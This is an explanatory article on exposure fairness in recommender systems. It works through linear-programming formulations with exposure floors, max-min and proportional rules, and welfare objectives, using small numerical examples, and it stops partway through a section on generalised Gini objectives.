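# Equitable exposure in recommendation: linear programs that balance matches against spreading traffic across providers

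## Why recommenders concentrate traffic, and what a linear program can change

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Music services, shops, video apps and volunteering sites all use one. Each item has a provider, such as the artist who recorded a song, the seller who listed a lamp or the charity that needs a driver. People mostly respond to the items they are shown, so a recommender also determines how much attention each provider gets. Researchers call this attention exposure, while platforms tend to call it traffic. In its simplest form, it is the number of times the system shows a provider to a user.

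Recommenders that rank by predicted relevance alone tend to send most of the exposure to a few providers. A platform that wants a wider spread can instead maximise the number of successful recommendations while guaranteeing a certain amount of exposure to every provider, or to certain small or marginalised ones. This optimisation problem can be written as a linear program, a kind of problem people have known how to solve since the 1940s.

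### Estimating, then allocating

A recommender works in two steps. First, a statistical model uses past behaviour to estimate how likely each user is to respond to each provider by clicking, buying, listening or signing up. Such a response is a match, and w_ij is the estimated probability that user i matches with provider j if the system shows j to i. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) interpret w_ij as a click-through rate or a purchase probability. Second, the system allocates the limited number of places, or slots, in each user's recommendations.

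Real systems are more complicated. In a comparison of social media feeds for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy describe a pipeline in which the platform gathers hundreds to hundreds of thousands of candidate items, scores them by predicted outcomes such as likes or watch time, and assembles the feed, adjusting for variety and inserting advertisements. Scoring is the estimation step, but gathering and assembly also affect who gets the slots.

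Recommenders can concentrate traffic when they give each slot to the provider with the highest score for that user, because this rule uses only the order of the scores and ignores the size of the gaps. The rule is hard to fault for one user considered alone, but across many users it can turn a tiny lead into all of the traffic. Suppose 100 users have one slot each, and provider A has a match probability of 0.101 with every user, while B, C and D each have 0.100. A gets all 100 slots, and the expected number of matches is 10.1. An even split of 25 slots each would yield 10.025, so shutting out three of the four providers gains less than a tenth of a match. Few real models can predict one person's response to within a tenth of a percentage point, so A's lead might be noise.

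How unevenly a recommender spreads traffic depends on how much users agree. Greenwood and colleagues give an example with two items and two equal groups of users with opposite tastes. Showing everyone their favourite then divides the exposure evenly, and no user gets a worse recommendation. If all the users share the same favourite, showing it to everyone leaves the second item with no exposure, and giving the second item any slot means a worse recommendation for some user.

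Their own data fall somewhere between those extremes. They built a prototype recommender for new preprints on arXiv, the repository where scientists post papers before journal publication, and found that on average more than 47% of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any user, even when there were as many users as papers. If each user had one slot and each user's favourite were a random paper, about 37% of papers would be nobody's favourite (the fraction is (1 − 1/n)^n for n users and n papers). So chance could explain a good part of the 47%, with overlapping tastes adding to it. Choosing for each user separately leaves a large share of a catalogue with almost no exposure even when tastes vary a lot.

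VolunteerMatch, a large American site that connects volunteers with charities, got a similar result with much less personalisation. Users typed in a zip code and received a list of openings sorted by distance and by how recently a charity had added them, according to Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026). Everyone in a zip code saw the same list, and people applied to whatever was near the top. Some organisations had more volunteers than they could handle while others had none. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm*, a paper on the ranking that later replaced this one, reports that the site had intended its ranking to maximise total sign-ups, and that as a result the same few opportunities kept appearing on top.

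### Who has a stake in the allocation

In their survey *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues distinguish the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers of the items, and the organisation that runs the system. Consumers want relevant suggestions, and providers want people to see them. The platform makes money by connecting the two, so it needs both to stay. A provider whom the system never recommends may lose interest and leave, and the survey cites Etsy, the craft marketplace, as a business that faces this risk.

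Edelson, Haugen and McCoy report that TikTok sometimes uses its ranking algorithm to make sure a creator gets a minimum number of views, as encouragement to keep posting. This is effectively an exposure floor, though TikTok applies it selectively and for its own commercial reasons.

Concentrated traffic hurt users of VolunteerMatch as well as the charities at the bottom of the list. Daniela Saban, the Stanford professor who worked on the platform's ranking, gives the example of an opening that needs one volunteer and gets 50 sign-ups. The other 49 people end up disappointed and may be less inclined to apply for anything else.

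### Measuring the spread

You need a measure to compare how well allocations spread exposure, and the usual measures can disagree. The crudest is the lowest exposure any provider receives. Another is the share of providers with at least one match. VolunteerMatch defined equity similarly, as the number of opportunities with at least one connection each week. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) uses coverage, the percentage of a catalogue that recommendations reach.

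The Lorenz curve takes in the whole distribution. Line the providers up from least to most exposed, and plot what share of all exposure the bottom 10%, 20%, 30% and so on receive together. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal, and the more the curve sags below it, the more unequal the distribution. The Gini coefficient turns the sag into a single number, twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, give the equivalent formula, here with e_j for the exposure of provider j, n for the number of providers and μ for their mean exposure:

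G = (1 / 2n²μ) · Σ_j Σ_l |e_j − e_l|

The Gini coefficient is the average gap in exposure between all pairs of providers, divided by twice the mean exposure. It is 0 when all providers have equal exposure and 1 − 1/n when one of n providers has all of it. That maximum is close to 1 with many providers but only 0.75 with four.

Here are four ways to divide the 100 slots from the earlier example:

| Slots for A, B, C, D | Expected matches | Lowest exposure | Expected share of providers with a match | Exposure of the bottom 25%, 50%, 75% | Gini |
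|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 10.100 | 0 | 25% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.75 |
| 75, 20, 5, 0 | 10.075 | 0 | 57% | 0%, 5%, 25% | 0.60 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 10.085 | 5 | 56% | 5%, 10%, 15% | 0.60 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 10.025 | 25 | 93% | 25%, 50%, 75% | 0 |

The two middle rows have the same Gini coefficient and nearly the same share of providers with a match, but one leaves D with no showings while the other guarantees every provider five. The Gini coefficient alone is therefore not enough to judge how the worst-off provider fares.

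### How concentrated large platforms are

Recent counts from large platforms show that a small share of items draws most of the traffic, though none of them isolates the recommender's part in this. The *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026), from the music-data company Luminate, covers 253 million tracks. In 2025, 88% of them had a thousand streams or fewer, and 120.5 million had ten or fewer. The 541,000 tracks with between one million and 50 million streams each, about 0.2% of the catalogue, took 49.4% of all streams. Another 12,000 or so tracks had more than 50 million each. Even counted at the minimum for their brackets, these would add about 19% of all streams, so roughly one track in 450 drew at least two-thirds of streams worldwide.

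Video traffic looks similarly concentrated. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) draws random samples of YouTube by guessing video addresses. By its figures, a video with 150 views ranks above about two-thirds of the site, and one with 1,000 to 10,000 views is in the top tenth. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly all the videos still available from one hour of posting in April 2024, over five million. They averaged 2,533 views, but the most common count was around 100, as happens when a few very popular videos raise the average.

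These are counts of what people played and watched, including songs they searched for by name and home videos that the uploader never meant for strangers. Evidence about recommendations comes from smaller tests. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021), in *A Graph-based Approach for Mitigating Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, ran three standard algorithms on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, and sorted the films into ten equal groups by how often each algorithm recommended them. The most visible group reached roughly 65 to 80% of users, depending on the algorithm, and the next group reached 10 to 19%. Suppliers showed the same steep drop. So the concentration is present in the algorithm's output before any user has made a choice, at least on this dataset.

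Pecile and colleagues tracked posts, likes and comments on X, YouTube and Gab, and found that inequality stayed stable over time within each platform, despite large differences in size, topic and moderation. They suggest that inequality that persists under such different designs may reflect limits on human attention that a design change alone cannot remove. That may be right, but likes and comments come after exposure, which platforms directly control. The data don't show how far engagement would shift if a platform changed who it showed.

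### Slot allocation as a linear program

A linear program chooses numbers to make a weighted sum of them as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums of the same numbers within fixed limits. A textbook example is a bakery deciding how many loaves and cakes to make with limited flour and oven time. Its profit is a weighted sum of the two quantities, and so are the flour and oven time it uses. Standard software can find the best plan and prove that no better one exists.

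Slot allocation can also be written as a linear program. The variables are the allocations x_ij, where x_ij is the probability that the system shows provider j to user i. Expected matches are the sum of w_ij times x_ij over all users and providers, where w_ij is the match probability for that pair. Each user's allocations must add up to the number of slots that user has. A provider's exposure is the sum of its allocations across users, and an exposure floor, usually written L, is the minimum exposure a provider must receive. These relationships are linear because doubling the chance of showing a provider to a user doubles both the exposure and the expected matches from that pair.

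With a floor of 20 slots per provider in the four-provider example, the best plan gives A 40 slots and the others 20 each. The Gini coefficient drops from 0.75 to 0.15 and expected matches from 10.1 to 10.04. This calculation is trivial because all users are identical. When users differ, the floor links their recommendations, because each slot B gets from one user reduces the number it must get from the others. The solver assigns B to the users who lose least by seeing it. Greenwood and colleagues likewise point out that a platform with a fairness constraint for items can no longer choose each user's recommendations independently.

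Early research recommenders suggested newsgroup posts, music or restaurants and had no part in any sale, so their designers had little reason to think about providers. Economists, meanwhile, were developing a theory of platforms that serve two sides at once, which Abdollahpouri and colleagues date to Rochet and Tirole's 2003 work on two-sided markets. Recommender researchers took up the theme in 2016 and 2017 under the name of multistakeholder recommendation. On the algorithmic side, Mansoury and colleagues describe how Adomavicius and Kwon treated recommendation as a network flow problem, which is a special kind of linear program, and maximised the number of different items that reach someone. In 2017 Antikacioglu and Ravi extended this to targets for how often each item should appear. In 2018 Singh and Joachims proposed a general framework for ranking that maximises usefulness to users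 subject to fair-exposure constraints, and much of the later work builds on it.

This form has two drawbacks. A weighted sum counts the fiftieth sign-up for a one-person job as much as the first, so a plain linear program would not account for the waste that Saban describes. An exposure floor for every provider also applies to providers whom nobody wants. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives a small example in which one of three creators is of low value to every user. The floor forces the system to recommend that creator anyway, which lowers immediate utility.

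The program also takes the match probabilities as given. Mansoury and colleagues note that recommenders learn from interactions shaped by their own earlier recommendations, so the score of a rarely shown provider is based on little data. If that score is too low, the program will overestimate the matches lost with each slot it gives that provider. A floor may help a little, because the extra showings produce data that can improve the estimate.

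## The basic program, with a worked example

Suppose a platform has m users with k slots each, and n providers who could fill them. In symbols, the slot-allocation program has four lines:

Maximise Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_ij, subject to

Σ_j x_ij = k for every user i

Σ_i x_ij ≥ L for every provider j

0 ≤ x_ij ≤ 1 for every user i and provider j

The top line is the expected number of matches, the line with k fills each user's slots exactly, and the line with L is the exposure floor. Without the floor, the program splits into m separate problems, one per user, and the solution to each is the k providers with the highest scores. The last line keeps every allocation a valid probability. It also prevents the program from giving two of a user's slots to the same provider, which would otherwise maximize expected matches.

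This program has the same structure as the diet problem, an old example that Boyd and Vandenberghe use in *Convex Optimization* to illustrate linear programs. In the diet problem, the goal is to find the cheapest mix of foods that contains enough of every nutrient. Here, exposure floors replace the nutrient minimums, and lost matches replace the cost of the food.

In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) study nearly the same program, using it to re-rank the output of an existing recommender. They divide each user's total by that user's best score, so that people who rarely respond count as much as those who respond often. Greenwood and colleagues make the same division but maximise the outcome of the worst-off user instead of the total. These programs get large quickly. One dataset that Seputis and colleagues use has 10,000 users and 10,000 producers, so there are 100 million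 allocations to choose.

### Six users and three providers

A much smaller example shows how the program behaves. It has six users, u1 to u6, with one slot each, and three providers, A, B and C. The table gives the match probabilities, and its last two columns give the expected matches lost by showing provider B or C to a user instead of A.

| User | A | B | C | Loss if moved to B | Loss if moved to C |
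|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| u2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| u3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| u4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| u5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| u6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A is everyone's favourite. With no floor, all six users see A, and the expected number of matches is 4.4.

A floor of 1 means that one user has to see B and another has to see C. The total falls least if u3, who likes B nearly as much as A, moves to B and u4 moves to C. Each move loses 0.1, so the total falls to 4.2.

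A floor of 2 requires moving one more user to B and one more to C. Moving u5 to B loses 0.2. Although u2 is more likely than u5 to match with B (0.5 against 0.4), u2 is also a very good match for A, so moving u2 would lose 0.3. The loss is the gap between a user's two scores, so a user who is lukewarm about every provider can often be moved with little loss. For C, the next smallest loss is 0.3, from moving u6. The total is now 3.7, and the three providers have equal traffic.

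At a floor of 1.5, B and C each need half a slot more than they had at a floor of 1, so the program splits u5 evenly between A and B, and u6 evenly between A and C. The total is 3.95. These halves are probabilities, so the platform still has to choose what to show u5 and u6, for instance by tossing a coin.

| Floor L | Users who see A | Users who see B | Users who see C | Traffic A/B/C | Expected matches |
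|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all six | none | none | 6/0/0 | 4.40 |
| 1 | u1, u2, u5, u6 | u3 | u4 | 4/1/1 | 4.20 |
| 1.5 | u1, u2, half of u5 and u6 | u3, half of u5 | u4, half of u6 | 3/1.5/1.5 | 3.95 |
| 2 | u1, u2 | u3, u5 | u4, u6 | 2/2/2 | 3.70 |

No other plan does better. The two users who can move to B with the least loss in match quality are u3 and u5, and for C they are u4 and u6. These pairs don't overlap, so both providers can get their lowest-loss users. In real cases the pairs usually overlap, and a solver is needed to work out which provider gets a different user.

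When each user has one slot, the linear program has a best solution in which the number of allocations exceeds the number of users by at most the number of floors that constrain the answer. At a floor of 1.5, only B's and C's floors do, so two users are split. Greenwood and colleagues prove a similar result for users grouped into K types, with identical tastes within each type. In their version, some best solution shows at most K − 1 items to more than one type.

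A whole-number floor never forces the basic program to split an allocation, because the program is a network flow problem, and network flow problems with whole-number limits always have a best solution in whole numbers. Ordinary linear programming can therefore find a yes-or-no answer. Seputis and colleagues restrict allocations to 0 or 1, because a film either appears in someone's top ten or does not, and describe the resulting program as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large instance. That is true of yes-or-no programs in general, but not of the basic program with a whole-number floor. The difficulty can come in with the extra conditions they study, such as a minimum for total sales value.

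### Why each unit of floor costs more than the last

Raising the floor from 0 to 1 in the example reduces expected matches by 0.2, and raising it from 1 to 2 reduces them by another 0.5. The second drop is larger because the program first makes the moves that lose the fewest matches. It moves u3 and u4 in the first step, then u5 and u6 in the second. A plot of expected matches against the floor is a straight line that drops gently to 4.2, followed by a steeper one down to 3.7.

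This bend is a general property of linear programs. *Lecture 3* (2026), from a course at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), proves it for any costs and requirements, and the example shows the idea of the proof. If a coin toss chooses between the plans for floors of 1 and 2, every provider's average exposure is at least 1.5, and the expected number of matches is 3.95, halfway between 4.2 and 3.7. The best plan for a floor of 1.5 must therefore give at least 3.95 expected matches. By the same reasoning, the curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points. It consists of straight segments, each at least as steep as the one before. The slope also has a counterpart for each provider, which is the number of matches lost when that provider's floor alone rises by a unit. The lecture's term for this is a shadow price, also known as a dual price.

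In the three-creator example from *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, the total also falls faster as the floor rises, though the paper doesn't work out the slopes. There are two groups of 100 users and one group of 10, with one slot per user. Creator 1 has a relevance score of 0.9 for both large groups. Creator 2 scores 0.9 with the small group and 0.4 with one of the large ones. Creator 3 scores 0.1 with the small group and zero with everyone else. Without a floor, the best total is 189. Up to a floor of five showings per creator, each showing added to the floor lowers the total by 0.8, because Creator 3 can take small-group users that Creator 2 can spare. From five to ten, the loss is 1.0 per added showing, because Creator 2 needs its small-group users back and Creator 3 has to take users from the large groups instead. Beyond ten, the loss is 1.4, because Creator 2 already has the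 whole small group and must take users from a large group too. At a floor of 10% of all showings, or 21 per creator, the total has dropped by 24.4, about 13%. Creator 3, which scores low with everyone, accounts for 18.9 of that.

Because of this bend, a single figure for the matches lost to fairness can mislead. In the six-user example, full equality reduces matches by 16%, while a floor half as high reduces them by 4.5%. A platform that tested only full equality would conclude that floors greatly reduce matches, and one that tested only a low floor could underestimate the loss from raising it.

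### Putting a weight on the lowest exposure

A platform can add a reward for a high minimum exposure to the objective instead of fixing a floor. *P-MMF* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) does this for a re-ranking system in which users arrive one at a time. It maximises users' preference scores plus λ times the lowest provider exposure, after dividing each provider's exposure by its own weight. λ sets how many matches the platform would give up to raise the minimum by one unit.

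This objective doesn't fit a linear program as written, because the lowest exposure is not a weighted sum of the allocations. Suppose one plan gives two providers 2 and 0 showings, and another gives them 0 and 2. The lowest exposure is 0 in both plans, so a weighted sum would also be 0 for an even mix of the two. But the mix gives each provider 1 showing, so its lowest exposure is 1.

The standard remedy is one extra variable, t:

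Maximise Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_ij + λt, subject to

Σ_i x_ij ≥ t for every provider j

with the slot and probability lines as before. The new constraints keep t at or below every provider's exposure, and therefore at or below the lowest. Since λ is positive, a higher t always improves the objective, so at the best solution t equals the lowest exposure exactly. Every line is a weighted sum again. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the mirror image of this trick, for making the largest of several quantities as small as possible. By the time *Application of Programs with Maximin Objective Functions* appeared in the journal *Operations Research* in 1974, it was already well known that linear programming could solve problems of this type.

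In the six-user example, the weighted objective takes these values for four different weights:

| Weight λ | Floor 0 | Floor 1 | Floor 1.5 | Floor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **4.40** | 4.30 | 4.10 | 3.90 |
| 0.3 | 4.40 | **4.50** | 4.40 | 4.30 |
| 0.5 | 4.40 | **4.70** | **4.70** | **4.70** |
| 0.6 | 4.40 | 4.80 | 4.85 | **4.90** |

Any weight below 0.2 leaves B and C with nothing, because the reward for raising the floor from 0 to 1 is smaller than the 0.2 matches lost. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.5 produces a floor of exactly 1, and any weight above 0.5 produces full equality. A floor of 1.5 is optimal only at a weight of exactly 0.5, where it ties with every other floor from 1 to 2, and the solver may return any of them. With a constraint instead of a weight, setting L to 1.5 produces a floor of 1.5.

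*Decision Methods and Models*, lecture notes for a master's course in computer science, explains that when a problem has finitely many solutions, a range of weights often leads to the same one, and some good compromises may correspond to no weight. Similarly, each corner of a linear program's trade-off curve has a range of weights, while all the points along a straight segment share a single weight. If moving u5 and u6 had reduced matches by 0.2 in total, as moving u3 and u4 did, no weight would have singled out a floor of 1 either, and the answer would have jumped from no floor to full equality at a weight of 0.2.

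The example exaggerates this problem because it has only six users. With a million users, the gaps between scores are spread out, the curve has many short segments, and a small change in λ usually makes a small change in the floor. Tuning λ is still awkward because it has no natural unit. If the example used average matches per user instead of the total, as Xu and colleagues do, the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 would shrink to about 0.03 and 0.08 unless exposure were divided by the same factor. *Guaranteeing Accuracy and Fairness under Fluctuating User Traffic* (2024) criticizes most existing methods for controlling the minimum exposure only through a parameter of this kind, which is hard to adjust.

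Greenwood and colleagues call the constraint and the added term conceptually dual to each other, and expect them to behave alike. This is right for a fixed set of users, apart from the ties. When traffic changes, the constraint still guarantees the same minimum exposure, however many matches are lost, whereas the weight limits the loss but doesn't guarantee any exposure. Suppose only u1, u2 and u6 turn up one day. Showing all three A would give 2.3 expected matches. A floor of 1 moves u2 to B and u6 to C, which reduces expected matches to 1.7, a loss of 0.6 compared with 0.2 on the full day. A weight of 0.3, which produced a floor of 1 on the full day, now produces no floor.

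*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* favours a weight in the objective over a hard constraint at every step, since the platform can then balance fairness and engagement over a longer period. This is a good argument against an exposure floor every minute, but a weaker one against a weekly or monthly floor, which also lets busy periods make up for quiet ones. A provider who has to pay rent probably cares more about guaranteed exposure than about how much engagement the platform gives up to provide a little more of it.

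### When no allocation can meet the floor

The number of slots limits how high the floor can be. In the six-user example, three providers with a floor of 2 use all six slots, and a floor of 2.1 would take 6.3. In general, the number of providers n times the floor cannot exceed the number of users times k, the number of slots per user. If any provider can be shown to any user, every floor within this limit is possible, because showing each provider to each user with probability k/n gives all providers an equal share of the slots.

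Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, arrive at the same condition for a platform whose creators each need a minimum audience to stay. The creators' required audiences can't add up to more than the total number of recommendations. If they do, the platform has to choose which creators to keep. The program therefore has an additional yes-or-no variable for each creator and applies the minimum only to the creators it keeps. This makes the problem harder than a linear program, because a creator can't be partly kept.

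A platform can avoid setting an impossible floor by first computing the highest minimum it could achieve and then requiring only a fraction of it. Greenwood et al. and Seputis et al. both set their constraints this way, with the fraction given by a parameter γ between 0 and 1. In the six-user example, the highest minimum is 2, so a γ of 0.5 gives a floor of 1.

This can make a guarantee look stronger than it is. One dataset in the study by Seputis and colleagues has 943 users and 1,680 films. With one slot per user and yes-or-no allocations, at least 737 films get no showing whatever the platform does, so the highest minimum is zero and so is any fraction of it. They report that producer fairness causes almost no loss to users with one slot each, but if the experiment followed their definition, the setup guaranteed that result for this dataset. With ten slots per user, the highest minimum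 is five showings, so the floor can affect the allocation.

Floors can also be impossible to meet when there are plenty of slots, because a recommender usually scores only a limited set of candidates for each user. If C is a candidate only for u4, its exposure can't exceed 1, so a floor of 2 is impossible. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) argues that equal exposure is impossible in general for this reason. Its proof counts one equation for every pair of producers and concludes that there are too many to satisfy, but this is an overcount, because A = B and B = C already imply A = C. The conclusion still holds because a producer who appears in very few candidate sets can't reach the average however the platform allocates the slots. An exposure guarantee applied only after the platform has chosen the candidates may come too late to help the providers who most need it.

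### What the program takes for granted

The plans above are optimal only if the match probabilities in the table are right. Suppose the true probability that u4 matches with C is 0.3, not 0.6. The plan for a floor of 1 then yields 3.9 matches, while moving u6 instead of u4 would have yielded 4.0. Errors like this are more common than the model's average accuracy suggests, because the program moves the users with the smallest gaps, and a gap is often small because the model has overrated the less popular provider. A floor therefore tends to lose somewhat more matches than the program predicts, unless the model systematically underrates the providers it rarely shows.

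The program also treats all k slots as equally visible. Seputis and colleagues state this assumption and admit that it breaks down for ranked feeds. It does no harm with one slot per user, but with ten, the program could meet a provider's floor by putting that provider at the bottom of many lists, where few people would look. The program also counts each match separately, as though someone who has just bought a lamp were as likely as before to buy the next lamp on the list.

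Another assumption is that a provider can handle any number of matches. This is reasonable for songs and articles, which don't run out, but badly wrong for a charity with a single opening, where a floor can increase the number of places filled. Suppose A, B and C are charities that each need one volunteer, and users decide independently. With no floor, A gets 4.4 expected sign-ups and B and C get none, so the site fills one place. With a floor of 1 it fills 2.3 places on average, and with a floor of 2 it fills 2.5. In the linear program, these floors reduce expected matches by 0.2 and 0.7.

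A simple way to account for capacity is to cap a provider's exposure, as Xu and colleagues do alongside their weighted objective. The cap limits another weighted sum, so the program stays linear. In the six-user example, capping A at three showings moves u3 and u5 to B and u4 to C, which gives 4.0 expected matches and splits traffic 3/2/1 among A, B and C. The cap reduces A's load but doesn't guarantee C any exposure.

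*Recommend-to-Match with Random Supply Rejections* (2025) uses a more realistic model in which suppliers may turn down requests. The platform sends each request to several suppliers, sends each supplier at most one request at a time, and assigns the request to the best supplier who accepts. Recommending another supplier therefore adds value only if all the better suppliers refuse. Because the value of each recommendation depends on the others for the same request, the objective is no longer a weighted sum of the allocations, and the paper develops approximations.

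## What "equitable" can mean in the constraints

The worked example defined fairness as the same exposure floor for every provider. Researchers have proposed many other definitions, most of which tie a provider's exposure to another quantity, such as its total relevance, the size of its catalogue or a target it has stated.

In the table below, e_j is again the exposure of provider j, q_j is the sum of its match probabilities over all users, and c_j is the number of items it lists. Each row gives the best allocation under one rule for the six users and three providers from the example.

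| Rule | Formula | Exposure A/B/C | Expected matches | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 / 0 / 0 | 4.40 | linear |
| Equal floors of 2 | e_j ≥ 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 3.70 | linear |
| Proportional to relevance | e_j / q_j equal for all j | 3.3 / 1.65 / 1.05 | 4.055 | linear |
| Proportional to catalogue size, if A, B and C list 3, 3 and 6 items | e_j / c_j equal for all j | 1.5 / 1.5 / 3 | 3.25 | linear |
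| Quota of 3 for B and C together | e_B + e_C ≥ 3 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 4.00 | linear |
| Logarithmic welfare | add 0.5 · Σ_j log e_j to the objective | 3.43 / 1.45 / 1.12 | 4.07 | convex |
| Equal matches | Σ_i w_ij x_ij equal for all j | 1.17 / 2.15 / 2.68 | 3.11 | linear |
| Stated needs: two showings for B, 0.6 matches for C | e_B ≥ 2, Σ_i w_iC x_iC ≥ 0.6 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 4.00 | linear |

One row uses a logarithm, which makes its problem convex but no longer linear. Convex problems are a wider class that includes linear programs, and software can also solve them to a proven optimum, though usually with more computation.

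### Equal floors and max-min fairness

An equal floor is the easiest rule for a platform to explain and for a provider to check. Max-min fairness sets the floor as high as the slots allow:

Maximise min_j (e_j / γ_j)

The weights γ_j let a platform promise more exposure to some providers than to others. With equal weights, the rule maximises the lowest exposure. Xu and colleagues connect this rule to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. They also argue, on practical grounds, that the worst-off providers make up most of a platform and may leave without this support.

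Max-min raises the lowest exposure as far as possible but doesn't consider how the remaining exposure is divided. Suppose C is a candidate only for u4, so its exposure can't exceed 1. The highest possible minimum is then 1. Splits of 4/1/1 and 2.5/2.5/1 both reach it, although B gets two and a half times as much traffic in the second. If the platform breaks the tie by expected matches, B gets the smaller amount. One provider with a very small audience can thus lower the minimum guaranteed to everyone else.

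The usual fix is leximin, which maximises the lowest exposure, then the second-lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on. Each step is a linear program. Leximin would choose 2.5/2.5/1, which yields 3.85 expected matches, compared with 4.2 for 4/1/1. Both versions still give slots to a provider like Creator 3, whom hardly anyone wants.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

Proportional exposure gives a provider little traffic if few users are likely to respond to it. Each provider's share of the slots equals its share of the total match probability:

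e_j = m k · q_j / Σ_l q_l

In the six-user example, the totals are 4.4 for A, 2.2 for B and 1.4 for C. Dividing the six slots in proportion to these totals gives A 3.3, B 1.65 and C 1.05. The program shows B to u3 and C to u4, shows B to u5 with probability 0.65 and C to u6 with probability 0.05, and fills the rest with A. This yields 4.055 expected matches, 0.345 below the maximum, while equal traffic loses 0.7. The problem stays linear because the platform computes the totals before it solves for the allocation.

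The rule's weak point is its measure of merit, because past exposure shapes the match probabilities. Suppose the recommender has rarely shown C and underestimates its match probability by a third for every user. C's true probabilities then total 2.1, which would entitle it to 1.45 slots, but the rule gives it 1.05.

The distortion can also grow over time. Under the proportional allocation, A gets 2.48 of the 4.055 expected matches, or 61%, although its share of the scores is 55%. If the platform then measures merit by counting matches, A gets 61% of the slots in the next round and 66% in the one after that, even if users' tastes don't change. An equal floor can't drift like this because it doesn't depend on the scores.

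Proportional exposure has another flaw, even when every score is right. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* that it can reduce what users get and make traffic more unequal at the same time. Suppose three users have one slot each, and their favourites are P, Q and R, each with a match probability of 0.8. Users 2 and 3 also have a probability of 0.4 with P, and all other probabilities are zero. Showing everyone their favourite yields 2.4 matches and gives each provider one slot. But P's match probabilities add up to 1.6, against 0.8 each for Q and R, so the proportional rule gives P 1.5 slots and the other two 0.75 each. P gets the extra traffic because it is the second choice of users 2 and 3, who now see it a quarter of the time, and matches fall to 2.2. With more providers in the same pattern, the share of matches lost approaches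 one sixth, which is also the limit in Do and colleagues' proof.

A platform can soften the rule by penalising deviations from the proportional target instead of forbidding them. Do and colleagues use such a penalty as a point of comparison, and Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, in *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure*, use a similar one. In simplified form, with e_j* for the proportional target and β for the strength of the penalty:

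Maximise Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_ij − β · √( (1/n) Σ_j (e_j − e_j*)² )

The squares and the root make convex optimisation necessary. Penalising the absolute gaps |e_j − e_j*| instead would have much the same effect and keep the program linear, with one extra variable per provider.

Providers can be weighted by catalogue size, which doesn't depend on the model's scores. Xu and colleagues do this in their main experiments, so a seller with twice as many items needs twice the exposure to count as equally well off. This seems more reasonable than giving a label with 500 songs the same traffic as a singer with one, but providers can claim a larger share by uploading more. In the table, C has the lowest scores but gets half of the traffic because it lists half of the items. This gives 3.25 expected matches, fewer than under full equality.

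### Diminishing returns instead of a line

A floor treats the last showing below the line as essential and the next one above it as worth nothing extra. Concave welfare functions make the change gradual. Each additional showing still counts, but less than the one before. Do and colleagues apply this to both sides of the platform, and a simplified form of their objective is:

Maximise Σ_i ψ(u_i) + β Σ_j ψ(e_j)

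Here u_i is the expected number of matches for user i, and ψ is a function that rises more and more slowly. ψ(x) is x^α for α between 0 and 1, log x for α = 0, and −x^α for negative α. Lowering α makes the objective favour users with the fewest expected matches more strongly, and the result approaches leximin as α approaches minus infinity.

The table's welfare row keeps the users' side linear and uses the logarithm for providers, with a weight of 0.5. This gives A 3.43 slots, B 1.45 and C 1.12. The allocation shifts smoothly as the weight changes, whereas putting a weight on the lowest exposure alone makes it jump from 4/1/1 to 2/2/2 at 0.5. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, every provider gets some exposure, but the objective doesn't guarantee any particular amount.

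Do and colleagues justify their objective with Lorenz dominance. Their generalised Lorenz curve plots running totals instead of shares, starting with the lowest exposure, then the sum of the two lowest, and so on. For a split of 2/2/2 the totals are 2, 4 and 6, and for 4/1/1 they are 1, 2 and 6. One allocation dominates another if its curve is never lower and is higher somewhere. They call an allocation fair if no alternative dominates it for users or for providers without lowering the other side's curve at some point. They prove that maximising their welfare objective gives a fair allocation whenever returns diminish on both sides and both sides have some weight.

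Proportional exposure fails the test in the three-user case. Its running totals for providers are 0.75, 1.5 and 3, compared with 1, 2 and 3 when everyone sees their favourite. For users, they are 0.7, 1.4 and 2.2, compared with 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. But the test leaves most of the decision open. Both 2/2/2 and 4/1/1 pass in the six-user example, because providers do better under one and users under the other. Do and colleagues leave that choice to whoever runs the system.

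Generalised Gini objectives also reward the bottom most, but they remain linear. Sort the exposures from lowest to highest, write e_(r) for the r-th lowest, and give each position a weight that never increases as r goes up:

Maximise Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_ij + β Σ_r a_r e_(r), with a_1 ≥ a_2 ≥ … ≥ a_n ≥ 0

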